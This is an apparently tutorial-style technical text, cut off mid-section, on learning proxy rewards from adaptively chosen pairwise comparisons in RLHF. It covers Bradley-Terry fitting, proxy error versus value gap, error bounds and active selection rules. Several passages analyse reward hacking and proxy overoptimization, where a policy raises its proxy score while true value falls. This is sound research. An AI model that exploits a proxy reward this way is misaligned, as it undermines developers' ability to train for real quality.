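# Learning proxy rewards from adaptively chosen pairwise comparisons, and the gap to true value

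## Pairwise comparisons, the proxy reward and the true value

Reward learning from pairwise comparisons turns judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" into a numerical score. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. After many such choices, a statistical model gives every answer a score, and a further procedure adjusts a system until its answers score highly. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models to follow instructions. It is useful because hardly anyone can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can tell which of two summaries they like better. However, the score is only a proxy for the quality of the answers, which nobody observes directly, and a system can raise its score without giving better answers.

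Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern use in machine learning to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring a program's objective from preferences instead of numerical rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the work that most later papers cite. Their raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of comparisons was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tried. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to GPT-3. The formulation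 with adaptive selection and two possible worlds comes from Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a September working paper that also contains a theorem about how much a learner with a limited number of questions can lose.

### From comparisons to a policy

A *context* x is a situation that calls for an answer, such as a chatbot prompt, and a *response* a is one of the finitely many possible answers to it. Each context is a random draw from a distribution μ. A *policy* π assigns each response a probability π(a|x) in each context. A language model is a policy, since the same prompt yields different texts on different runs, some far more often than others.

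A comparison consists of a context and two responses, a and b. The rater returns a binary label, y = 1 for a and y = 0 for b. Raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the label is random, and the thing to model is the probability that a wins. The *logistic preference model*, which is Bradley and Terry's model under another name, ties that probability to a reward function r:

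P(y = 1 | x, a, b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The sigmoid σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give σ(0) = 0.5, so either option is equally likely to be preferred. A reward advantage of 1 gives 0.73, an advantage of 3 gives 0.95, and a disadvantage of 1 gives 0.27.

To collect labels under *adaptive selection*, the learner chooses each comparison based on the earlier answers. In Gaikwad's protocol, for instance, a context arrives at random, and the learner uses the context and the history so far to decide whether to use one of its n questions on it. The learner then fits the logistic model by maximum likelihood, which finds the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. That function is the *proxy reward* r̂.

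Last comes the policy. The usual objective favours a high average proxy reward and charges for distance from a base policy π_0, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximise E[r̂(x, a)] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_0).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_0, averaged over contexts, and λ is the *optimisation strength*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who write β for 1/λ, give the solution in closed form:

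π_λ(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) · exp(λ r̂(x, a)).

At λ = 0 this is the base policy. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap the divergence at a budget K instead of penalizing it. Rafailov and colleagues fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The fit is still logistic, with β log(π(a|x)/π_0(a|x)) in place of the reward.

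### True value, proxy value and possible worlds

The *true reward* is how good a response really is. The learner never sees it, so more than one true reward function may be possible, and we use w to index them. A *possible world* w consists of a true reward function r_w and a labeling rule p_w(a ≻ b | x), the probability that raters in that world prefer a to b. The labels may follow the logistic model with r_w as the reward, but they don't have to. For example, raters in some possible worlds systematically favor responses that sound confident but are nonsense.

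Averaging a reward over contexts and responses gives the value of a policy. Its *true value* in world w and its *proxy value* are

V_w(π) = E_x[ Σ_a π(a|x) r_w(x, a) ] and V̂(π) = E_x[ Σ_a π(a|x) r̂(x, a) ].

The proxy value has no index w because one can compute it without knowing which world is actual. The best policy in world w, written π^w, maximises V_w. With no penalty for divergence, it picks the response with the highest true reward in every context.

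Many papers call the true reward the "gold" reward, and in experiments it is usually another model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion. Both groups then trained smaller proxies on its labels. Because the larger model defines the true reward, V_w can be measured on every response, which isn't possible with human raters.

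### Why values need a base policy

Adding the same number to the rewards of both responses in a comparison does not change the difference between them, so the probability of the label stays the same. The number can vary from prompt to prompt. If r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + f(x), then r and r′ give the same label probabilities for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and no number of these comparisons can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues also show that r and r′ lead to the same KL-regularised policy, because the factor exp(λ f(x)) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt equally and cancels.

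For choosing a policy, then, the missing zero point is harmless. For reading the proxy value it is not. Replacing r̂ by r̂ + f raises V̂ by the average of f(x), for every policy alike. Suppose a policy has a proxy value of 3.0 and a true value of 1.2. It is tempting to conclude that the proxy overstates the policy by 1.8, but a different fit, equally faithful to every label, would put the proxy value at 0.4. What survives the shift is the difference between two policies under the same reward. So the sensible comparison sets the gain in proxy value over a fixed base policy against the gain in true value over that same policy. The discrepancy between the gains is the *proxy error* of π:

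D_w(π) = [V̂(π) − V̂(π_0)] − [V_w(π) − V_w(π_0)].

In practice, researchers set the zero by hand. Christiano and colleagues normalised their fitted rewards to mean zero, noting that the position of the rewards is "underdetermined". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* added a constant so that the labellers' answers scored zero on average. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model to make the initial policy average zero, so its scores measure gains over π_0. A single constant is enough for averages over one fixed distribution of prompts, but it does not make scores comparable between individual prompts, since f(x) may still differ between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the mean reward under a reference policy in each context, which removes f(x) and preserves every difference within a context.

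In the logistic model above, one unit of reward is the advantage that wins 73% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues divide the reward difference by a noise scale β before applying the sigmoid. If β is unknown, the labels determine only the ratio r/β, and a proxy fitted with β = 1 would need rescaling before a true gain could be subtracted from a proxy gain. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies against graded labels for a related reason. Their synthetic labels always went to the response with the higher gold reward, so they gave no information about the size of the difference.

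The base policy also serves as a floor for true value. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. It calls the result reward hacking when a policy optimised for that proxy has lower true value than the base policy, V_w(π) < V_w(π_0). This condition depends only on the true gain, so a policy can have a large proxy error and still be well above this floor.

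### Reward error, proxy error and value gap

"The proxy is off by so much" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

*Reward error* concerns the scores of individual responses: r̂(x, a) − r_w(x, a), once both rewards have a common zero. To summarise it in one number one has to choose a distribution of responses to average over, commonly the base policy's. *Proxy error*, D_w(π), belongs to one particular policy. The *value gap* compares two policies by true reward alone. For a policy π̂ obtained from the proxy, it is

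V_w(π^w) − V_w(π̂),

the true value lost by not having the best policy. Statisticians call it regret.

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and −5. The proxy scores the first two correctly but gives the third +5. The base policy produces the third response once in ten thousand tries, so the root-mean-square reward error averaged over the base policy is 0.1, which looks like an excellent fit. But the policy that maximises the proxy always gives the third response. Its proxy error is almost exactly 10, and its value gap is 1 − (−5) = 6.

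Large errors can also occur with a value gap of zero. For example, a proxy equal to twice the true reward has a reward error nearly everywhere, and its proxy error at any policy is as large as that policy's whole true gain, but maximising it still yields the best policy. The base policy always has a proxy error of zero by definition, however poor the fit and however bad the base policy.

An identity connects proxy error and value gap. Rearranging the definitions gives

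V_w(π^w) − V_w(π̂) = [V̂(π^w) − V̂(π̂)] + D_w(π̂) − D_w(π^w).

If π̂ maximises the proxy value, the bracket is zero or negative, and the value gap is at most D_w(π̂) − D_w(π^w). A large gap therefore requires the proxy to overestimate the chosen policy's gain or underestimate the best policy's. The second error is easy to overlook because nobody deploys the best policy, so evaluations never measure its proxy error.

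Published terms do not match these distinctions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward of a single response, which is a reward error with the sign reversed. Gao and colleagues plot the gap between proxy and gold scores, which they describe as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward. This is a proxy error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) computes the difference in true reward between a policy aligned to the gold reward and one aligned to the proxy. This is a value gap, but it is measured against a weaker policy than π^w because the KL penalty constrains both policies.

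A good score on the usual benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that optimizing a reward model will yield high true value. These benchmarks mostly report accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly in training. This happens when its scores barely separate the responses that the policy is likely to produce, because the training signal then almost vanishes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that no bound on regret can hold for all problems if it depends only on a reward model's pairwise error and a divergence term.

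### The running example

Suppose every prompt has only two possible responses, a0 and a1, where a0 is a short, cautious answer and a1 is a full, confident one. On most prompts, the full answer is somewhat better. On a few, such as questions about drug doses, it is either a great help or a serious mistake, and the raters can't easily tell which.

| Prompts | Share | Raters prefer a1 | True reward of a1 in world + | True reward of a1 in world − |
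|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 5% | 60% | 10 | −10 |

The reward of a0 is zero in both worlds and in the proxy. This loses no generality, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant per prompt, and neither gains nor value gaps depend on that constant. The reward of a1 is then its advantage over a0. On the easy prompts the raters follow the logistic model, since σ(1) = 0.73. On the hard prompts they prefer a1 equally often in both worlds, so the majority is right in world + and wrong in world −.

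The design follows Gaikwad, who also uses a small share of hard contexts and two worlds that differ only in those contexts. The settings listed for the paper's simulations include a 5% share of hard contexts and label probabilities ten percentage points away from 50/50. In Gaikwad's version, unlike in this example, easy contexts produce 50/50 labels, which carry no information, and rewards in the formal model lie between 0 and 1.

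In world +, the best policy gives a1 on every prompt, and its true value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. In world −, the best policy gives a1 on the easy prompts and a0 on the hard ones, and its true value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

The base policy chooses a0 or a1 with equal probability on every prompt. The general formula for π_λ then gives a1 probability σ(λ r̂(x, a1)), which is also the policy family in Gaikwad's paper. The base policy has a true value of 0.725 in world + and 0.225 in world −. Its value gap is 0.725 in both worlds, because on every prompt it loses, on average, half the difference in value between the better response and the worse one.

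## Fitting the logistic preference model

The learner uses maximum likelihood to estimate a reward function from comparison outcomes recorded as ones and zeros. It has no access to the percentages in the table above.

### The log-loss and its slope

Number the comparisons from 1 to n, and let comparison i set a_i against b_i in context x_i. A candidate reward function r implies a reward difference u_i = r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, b_i), and the logistic model turns this into a predicted probability p_i = σ(u_i) that a_i wins. The label y_i = 1 then has probability p_i, and y_i = 0 has probability 1 − p_i. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. This product is the *likelihood*. Taking its logarithm and flipping the sign gives the *log-loss*, which the learner minimises:

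ℓ(r) = −∑_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ].

A win that the model predicted at 95% adds 0.05 to the loss, and an upset against the same prediction adds 3.0.

Because the sigmoid has derivative σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to u_i is y_i − p_i, the label minus the predicted probability. If the predicted probability of a win is 0.6, a win gives a derivative of 0.4, which pushes the reward difference up, and a loss gives −0.6, which pushes it down. The second derivative of the negative log-likelihood is p_i(1 − p_i), which does not depend on the label. It is always positive, so the negative log-likelihood is convex in the reward differences and any local minimum is a global one.

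If raters compare a single pair 100 times and a wins 70, the slope is 70 − 100σ(u). It is zero when σ(u) = 0.7, so the estimate is û = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. With many parameters there is no such formula, and software searches step by step. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature and moves by the result. In the example above, the slope at u = 0 is 20 and the curvature is 25, so the first step moves to 0.8. At 0.8 the slope is 1.0 and the curvature is 21.4, so the second step gives 0.847.

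The curvature also determines the standard error. At the estimate, the curvature is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, so the standard error is 1/√21 ≈ 0.22 and a 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. A hundred labels on one question are enough to show that a is better, but not to estimate precisely how much better, since the upper end of the interval is about three times the lower end.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, split the expected log-loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the true label distribution, which does not depend on the reward function r. The second is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, which is zero when they match. So if the labels follow the logistic model for some reward function in the fitted class, that function minimises the expected loss.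 *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that the classical consistency results also assume that the data follow the model.

### Linear rewards and language-model features

Estimating a separate reward for every response, as a chess federation rates every player, works when each response appears in many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons. In reward learning, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. With 10,000 responses there are 5,000 labels, but it would take about 46,000 random comparisons just to link all the responses to each other.

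The way out is to describe responses by features and learn weights for the features. A linear reward has the form r_θ(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers and θ holds the d weights. Write z_i = φ(x_i, a_i) − φ(x_i, b_i) for the feature difference in comparison i. Then p_i = σ(θ·z_i), and the loss has

gradient −∑_i (y_i − p_i) z_i and curvature matrix ∑_i p_i(1 − p_i) z_i z_iᵀ.

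This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no intercept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) extends this interpretation to reward models in general. Each label now affects the estimated reward of every response that shares features with the compared pair, including responses nobody has compared.

For a language model, φ is usually the vector of activations that the model outputs once its last layer is removed, which summarises the prompt and the response. If developers freeze φ and train only θ, the problem stays convex. In practice they often train the whole network, as OpenAI did for its instruction-following version of GPT-3, so φ changes along with θ and the problem is no longer convex in the parameters.

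The features also limit which distinctions the proxy can make. In the running example, if "full answer to an easy prompt" and "full answer to a hard prompt" are separate features, then with plenty of labels the proxy reward is 1 on easy prompts and ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 on hard ones. With a single feature for "full answer", the fit pools both kinds of prompt and gives 0.97 on both.

### What the labels leave open

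If some direction v satisfies v·z_i = 0 for every comparison, then θ and θ + v have exactly the same likelihood. The constant per prompt from the previous section is an example, because a feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of z_i. A linear proxy will still produce scores that look comparable across prompts, because the weights learned from comparisons within prompts also set the score levels between prompts. Those levels come from the assumed linear form, not from any label. Comparing responses to different prompts would measure them, and Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. However, raters would then have to judge between responses to unrelated requests, such as a good limerick and good tax advice.

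Missing links between responses to the same prompt do more damage. Suppose raters have compared a with b and c with d, but have not compared a or b with c or d. Adding 5 to the rewards of c and d changes no label probability, yet it can change which of the four has the highest reward. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the compared items as a graph with an edge for each compared pair. Without features, the rewards are identifiable up to a single additive constant only if this graph is connected. Features can make rewards comparable across disconnected parts of the graph, but the comparisons may not determine every feature's weight. If the two responses in every comparison are equally long, for example, the labels don't constrain the weight on length, yet a policy can still write longer answers.

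The labels also don't determine the noise scale, the β of the previous section. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the scale comes from the raters, who add a personal error to each reward and pick the response with the larger sum. The logistic model follows if the difference between the two errors has a standard logistic distribution. With errors ten times as large, a 73% majority reflects an advantage of 10 instead of 1. The scale matters for π_λ, which depends on the product λr̂, so doubling the proxy has the same effect as doubling the optimisation strength. Sun and colleagues consider the scale unimportant because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best response unchanged, which is right for a policy that always takes the top-scoring response.

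### Pairs that always go one way

Suppose a wins ten comparisons out of ten. The likelihood is σ(u)¹⁰, which is 0.62 at u = 3, 0.94 at u = 5 and 0.9995 at u = 10. It keeps rising as u grows, so no finite estimate exists, and fitting software returns a larger u the longer it runs.

Lester Ford found in 1957 exactly when a unique finite estimate exists. As Fang and colleagues state it, one exists if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. For linear rewards the obstacle is separation, meaning that some weight vector θ gives θ·z_i the right sign in every comparison. Scaling up such a θ always improves the fit, so no finite estimate exists. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) describes a sharp threshold for separation in large problems, which depends on the number of features per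 observation and the strength of the signal. By a 1965 result of Thomas Cover, coin-flip labels are usually separable when n is below 2d, so a reward model with 4,000 features can typically fit 7,000 coin flips perfectly.

A norm bound ‖θ‖ ≤ B keeps the estimate finite by stopping it at the boundary, so the size of the resulting reward difference depends more on B than on the labels. A ridge penalty is gentler. Adding u²/2 to the loss of the ten-out-of-ten pair moves the minimum to where 10(1 − σ(u)) = u, at about u = 1.63. A record of 100 out of 100 gives 3.36, so the estimate still grows with the evidence, though slowly. For the pair with 70 wins in 100, the same penalty only moves the estimate from 0.85 to 0.81. Fang and colleagues note that such a penalty is equivalent to a prior over rewards, here a normal distribution with variance 1.

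Regularisation also determines whatever the labels leave open, without any warning. With a ridge penalty on each response's reward, the fitted rewards in every unconnected group average exactly zero. The fit for a, b, c and d above would therefore treat the two pairs as equally good on average, though no rater has compared a response from one pair with a response from the other.

### How much one label reveals

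The curvature p(1 − p) is the *Fisher information* of one label about the reward difference. Its inverse, divided by the number of labels, is approximately the variance of the estimate.

| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
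| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

When the reward difference u is large, the information per label is close to e^(−u), so each further unit of difference requires about 2.7 times as many labels to measure u with the same precision. Differences of 5 and 6, for example, are hard to tell apart because the higher-reward option wins 99.3% of comparisons at 5 and 99.8% at 6. They can be distinguished only by how often the lower-reward option wins, which at a difference of 5 is about once in 150 labels.

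Identifying the better response, by contrast, takes more labels when the difference is small. At a difference of 3, the majority of five labels is right 99.9% of the time. At a difference of 0.1, the same reliability takes about 3,800 labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports a theorem by Pukdee and colleagues that the number of labels needed for a correct ranking depends on the margin between the responses and on how well the comparisons connect them.

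Sun and colleagues recommend labelling pairs that are close in reward, because their error bound becomes very large when the rewards are far apart, but later favour comparisons across prompts, because larger reward differences lead to more correct labels. For a linear reward, neither extreme is best. A label's information about a weight is p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference, where p is the probability that the better response wins, so a near-tie between two almost identical responses gives very little information. With one feature, the most informative comparison has a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

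### An error bound for a fixed set of comparisons

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear, r_w = θ_w·φ, that no feature vector is longer than L, and that θ_w and the fitted θ̂ are no longer than B. They collect the compared feature differences in a matrix Σ_D = (1/n) ∑_i z_i z_iᵀ and measure errors in the norm ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv). For any ρ > 0 (their λ), with probability at least 1 − δ,

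‖θ̂ − θ_w‖_{Σ_D + ρI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + ρB² ).

With ρ = 0, the norm on the left is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences over the pairs in the dataset, so a small value means the proxy is accurate on comparisons like those already made. For a new pair with feature difference z, the error can be as large as the bound times √(zᵀ(Σ_D + ρI)⁻¹z). This factor is larger when the dataset has few comparisons in the direction of z. This dependence on the data is the simplest form of *coverage*, which also determines how much true value can be lost through reward error.

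On the right side of the bound, d is the number of weights that label noise can disturb. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% adds only 3.9 to d, which may be in the thousands, so the confidence level matters little. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the first term's contribution to the error. C is an unspecified constant, so the bound gives a rate but not a usable sample size.

The term ρB² covers directions without comparisons, where only the maximum length of θ_w is known. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this term does not vanish as n grows. The objection is weak for linear rewards because the fit does not use ρ, and Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing ρ proportional to 1/n, which makes the whole bound shrink.

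That leaves γ, the smallest curvature that any allowed comparison can have:

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

The lemma is printed with LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB, which is correct because the difference between two vectors of length L can have length 2L. In the proof, θ̂ minimises the loss, so its loss is no higher than that of θ_w. Moving away from θ_w by Δ raises the loss by at least a multiple of γ‖Δ‖², due to curvature, minus the slope's contribution at θ_w. That slope is an average of n independent terms, each z_i times the difference between a label and its true probability, and its size is about √(d/n). So ‖Δ‖ can be at most about √(d/n)/γ. This independence relies on the comparisons being fixed in advance. Adaptive selection violates that assumption, so bounds for that case need a different argument.

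The quantity 2LB is the largest reward difference that the assumptions allow. 1/γ is about 150 when 2LB is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Because the bound contains γ²n, going from 5 to 10 multiplies the labels needed for the same guarantee by more than 20,000. Part of this increase is real, as the table shows, and part comes from the proof, which treats every comparison as the most lopsided one allowed. The standard error for a single pair grows only like e^(u/2), while the bound grows like e^(2LB). A dataset of mostly close pairs will therefore give errors far below the bound. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) avoids this unfavourable dependence for a learner that chooses its comparisons adaptively, but its guarantee concerns regret, not the accuracy of the reward.

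### Neural reward models

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network on top of a fixed embedding also converges. They measure the error by a KL divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, capped so that one confident mistake cannot make it infinite. Up to logarithmic factors and network depth, this error shrinks like n to the power −(1+α)s/((1+α)s + d), where d is the dimension of the embedding, s is the smoothness of the true preference probabilities, and α is a regularity constant between 0 and 1. The theorem requires training to end close to the global minimum of the loss. A corollary extends the result to reward differences on "a large subset of the embedding space", with a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), so reward differences are again hardest to estimate for lopsided pairs.

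Convergence is extremely slow. With s = 2, α = 1 and only 100 embedding dimensions, the exponent is −1/26, so halving the error takes 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times as many labels. Language-model embeddings usually have thousands of dimensions. The theorem justifies the method in the limit but doesn't explain why reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons are useful. Presumably the rewards people care about vary along far fewer directions than the embedding has dimensions.

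Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, give a finite-sample bound on squared reward error that shrinks like n^(−s/(d+2s)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the input dimension and s is the smoothness of the true reward. The constant in the bound is larger when the reward range is wider or the comparison graph is poorly connected. In simulations with 16,384 training comparisons, ten-dimensional contexts and two responses, they fitted networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. The value gap first fell and then rose as the networks grew, with a wide flat region in between, so the exact size mattered little.

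Neither result concerns the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues bounded the parameter error for nonlinear rewards, but their bound contains a term that stays positive no matter how many labels there are. They left removing it as an open problem. Chen and colleagues removed it for the case where the sample is large enough, the parameter region is small enough, and the compared pairs give information about every direction in parameter space. The last condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ_D, built here from differences of reward gradients instead of features, to be positive.

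Many networks can't meet this condition. With the common ReLU activation, one can double all the weights into a hidden unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any output. Comparisons therefore provide no information about this change in the weights, and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee in that case. A bias in the output layer has the same effect, because it cancels from every reward difference. Their experiment uses an 84-parameter network without that bias.

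## How the next comparison is chosen

A learner usually has far more candidate comparisons than labels to spend. A thousand prompts with ten responses each already give 45,000 pairs.

### The selection loop

Nearly all adaptive selection methods repeat the same cycle. The learner fits the reward to the current labels, scores every candidate comparison, sends the highest-scoring one to a rater, and refits with the new label. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the cycle as a sequential experimental design and extends it to the choice of rater, so that the score ranks combinations of a comparison and a rater.

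Methods also differ in how much the learner may choose. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner pick the context and both responses. Gaikwad's learner can only accept or decline the contexts that arrive. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives every prompt exactly one comparison, so the learner chooses only the pair of responses.

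Raters work in parallel, so in practice the learner picks a whole batch of comparisons before refitting. Choosing the highest-scoring comparisons individually can fill the batch with near-duplicates. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, score the batch jointly, so a comparison counts for less if others in the batch already cover its direction. Finding the best batch exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so they use a linear approximation around the full pool. This approximation gives identical candidates the same score, so it only partly prevents duplication.

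### The least certain reward difference

Several rules start from the curvature matrix of the log-loss for a linear reward, here with a small ridge term ρ:

H = ∑_i p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) z_i z_iᵀ + ρI,

where the sum runs over the labelled comparisons and p̂_i is the fitted probability. The estimated reward difference of a candidate with feature difference z then has a standard error of about

width(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

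Active Preference Optimization (APO), the method of Das and colleagues, selects the context and pair with the largest width. This is a greedy form of *G-optimal design*, which distributes comparisons so that the largest width in the pool is as small as possible. *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of H, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weight vectors. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p̂(1 − p̂)·width(z)², so the greedy version selects the comparison with the largest p̂(1 − p̂)·width(z)². The factor p̂(1 − p̂) is the variance of the label, and it gives less weight to pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

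That factor can change the allocation a lot. If every pair has its own feature, APO equalises the standard errors, so a pair with a reward difference of 5 gets about 38 times as many questions as a tied pair, because each of its labels gives proportionally less information. Greedy D-optimal design gives both pairs about the same number. APO's allocation makes sense for a learner that must know the size of every difference, but it wastes questions if the learner only needs to know which response is better.

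Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design on the features of a reward model's last layer, partly because it is more convenient than the alternatives. A-optimal design, which minimises the summed variance of the weights, requires a matrix inverse, and G-optimal design requires a list of the predictions that matter.

Some versions drop the label variance. In their experiments, Das and colleagues replaced H with ∑ z_i z_iᵀ + ρI, which takes less computation to update. This matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so with frozen features the learner could choose the full sequence of comparisons before seeing any labels.

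Two simpler scores use only the fitted reward and ignore the width. *Entropy sampling*, also called uncertainty sampling, picks the pair with p̂ closest to 0.5, while the *maximum-difference* rule picks the pair with the largest predicted gap. In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues combined entropy with the maximum-difference rule in a method called Active Preference Learning. Their entropy measures how varied the language model's answers to a prompt are, not how close p̂ is to 0.5. They use it to choose prompts, then apply the maximum-difference rule to the pairs within those prompts.

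### Disagreement within an ensemble

The width formula assumes fixed features. When the whole network is trained, a common substitute is to fit several reward models, each with a different random start or resample of the labels, and ask about the pairs they disagree on most. Christiano and colleagues selected video clips this way in 2017 and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks.

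Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared frozen model. The mean of the ensemble is the estimate r̂(x, a), and a multiple of its standard deviation, added or subtracted, gives an upper bound r̄ and a lower bound r̲ for each response. One of the rules they test, InfoMax, picks the pair with the largest

σ(r̄(x, a) − r̲(x, b)) − σ(r̲(x, a) − r̄(x, b)),

the gap between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic probability that a wins. Because the sigmoid flattens out, this rule leans towards close pairs. If a difference is uncertain by 1 in each direction, the gap is 0.46 when the estimate is 0 and only 0.016 when the estimate is 5.

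If each response has its own bound, the standard deviation across the ensemble can include disagreement about a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt, which comparisons within that prompt can't determine. Measuring the ensemble's disagreement about the difference in reward between two responses avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

### Rules aimed at the policy

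Learning the reward equally well everywhere may not help the policy. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that a rule that targets reward uncertainty can spend questions on situations that a good policy never reaches. Their method is for tasks with many steps and a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It trains an ensemble of reward functions, computes a value function V_i for each, and selects the two trajectories that maximise

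|(V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)) − (V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂))|.

A large number means that members i and j disagree about how much better one trajectory is than the other, including its long-run consequences. The reported results on simulated robot-arm tasks are strong with as few as ten questions.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the policy into the design criterion. They minimise ½ tr(G I⁻¹), where I is the information about the human reward. In the notation used here,

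G = λ · E_x[ Cov_{a∼π_λ}( φ(x, a) ) ].

The covariance is computed over the responses the policy gives. If those responses hardly differ in some feature, an error in that feature's weight cannot change the policy much, so the criterion selects few questions about that weight.

Many of the labels in their setting also come from a language model acting as a judge, whose preferences differ from people's. Suppose the judge overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long answers to personal ones by the same amount. In a random sample, the two errors cancel in the weight on length. If the selection rule favors coding questions because they are more informative, the errors no longer cancel and the learned reward is biased. Du and colleagues therefore model the judge's deviation explicitly and count only the information about the human reward that remains after estimating that deviation.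 On data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, this lowered mean policy regret across 17 judges by 29.1% relative to the same design without the adjustment. The figure therefore measures the benefit of the correction, not of active selection.

Another family of rules comes from *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner must find the best option through pairwise comparisons. These rules favour responses that could turn out to be the best. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the top response under one with the top response under the other. MaxMinLCB deterministically picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and compares it with the opponent that produces that worst case.

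Randomness also avoids a difficult search. A learner can compute the width of every pair in a finite list of responses, but when a policy controls a robot over many steps, finding the two policies whose comparison would be most informative is intractable even in small problems. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead draw a weight vector from a normal distribution that is wide in the uncertain directions, train a policy for that reward, and compare one of its runs with a run of the previous policy. Centring the distribution on the current estimate favours policies that look good, while centring it on zero explores without regard to quality. A second version collects a batch of such runs and uses D-optimal design to choose which pairs to show a person.

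### Confidence width minus estimated margin

A wide interval does not always call for another label. If a learner is confident that a reward difference lies between 1.5 and 6.5, the better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build their rule on this observation. Let D(z) be the half-width of the confidence interval for a pair, a fixed multiple of width(z). They ask about the pair with the largest

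D(z) − |θ̂·z|.

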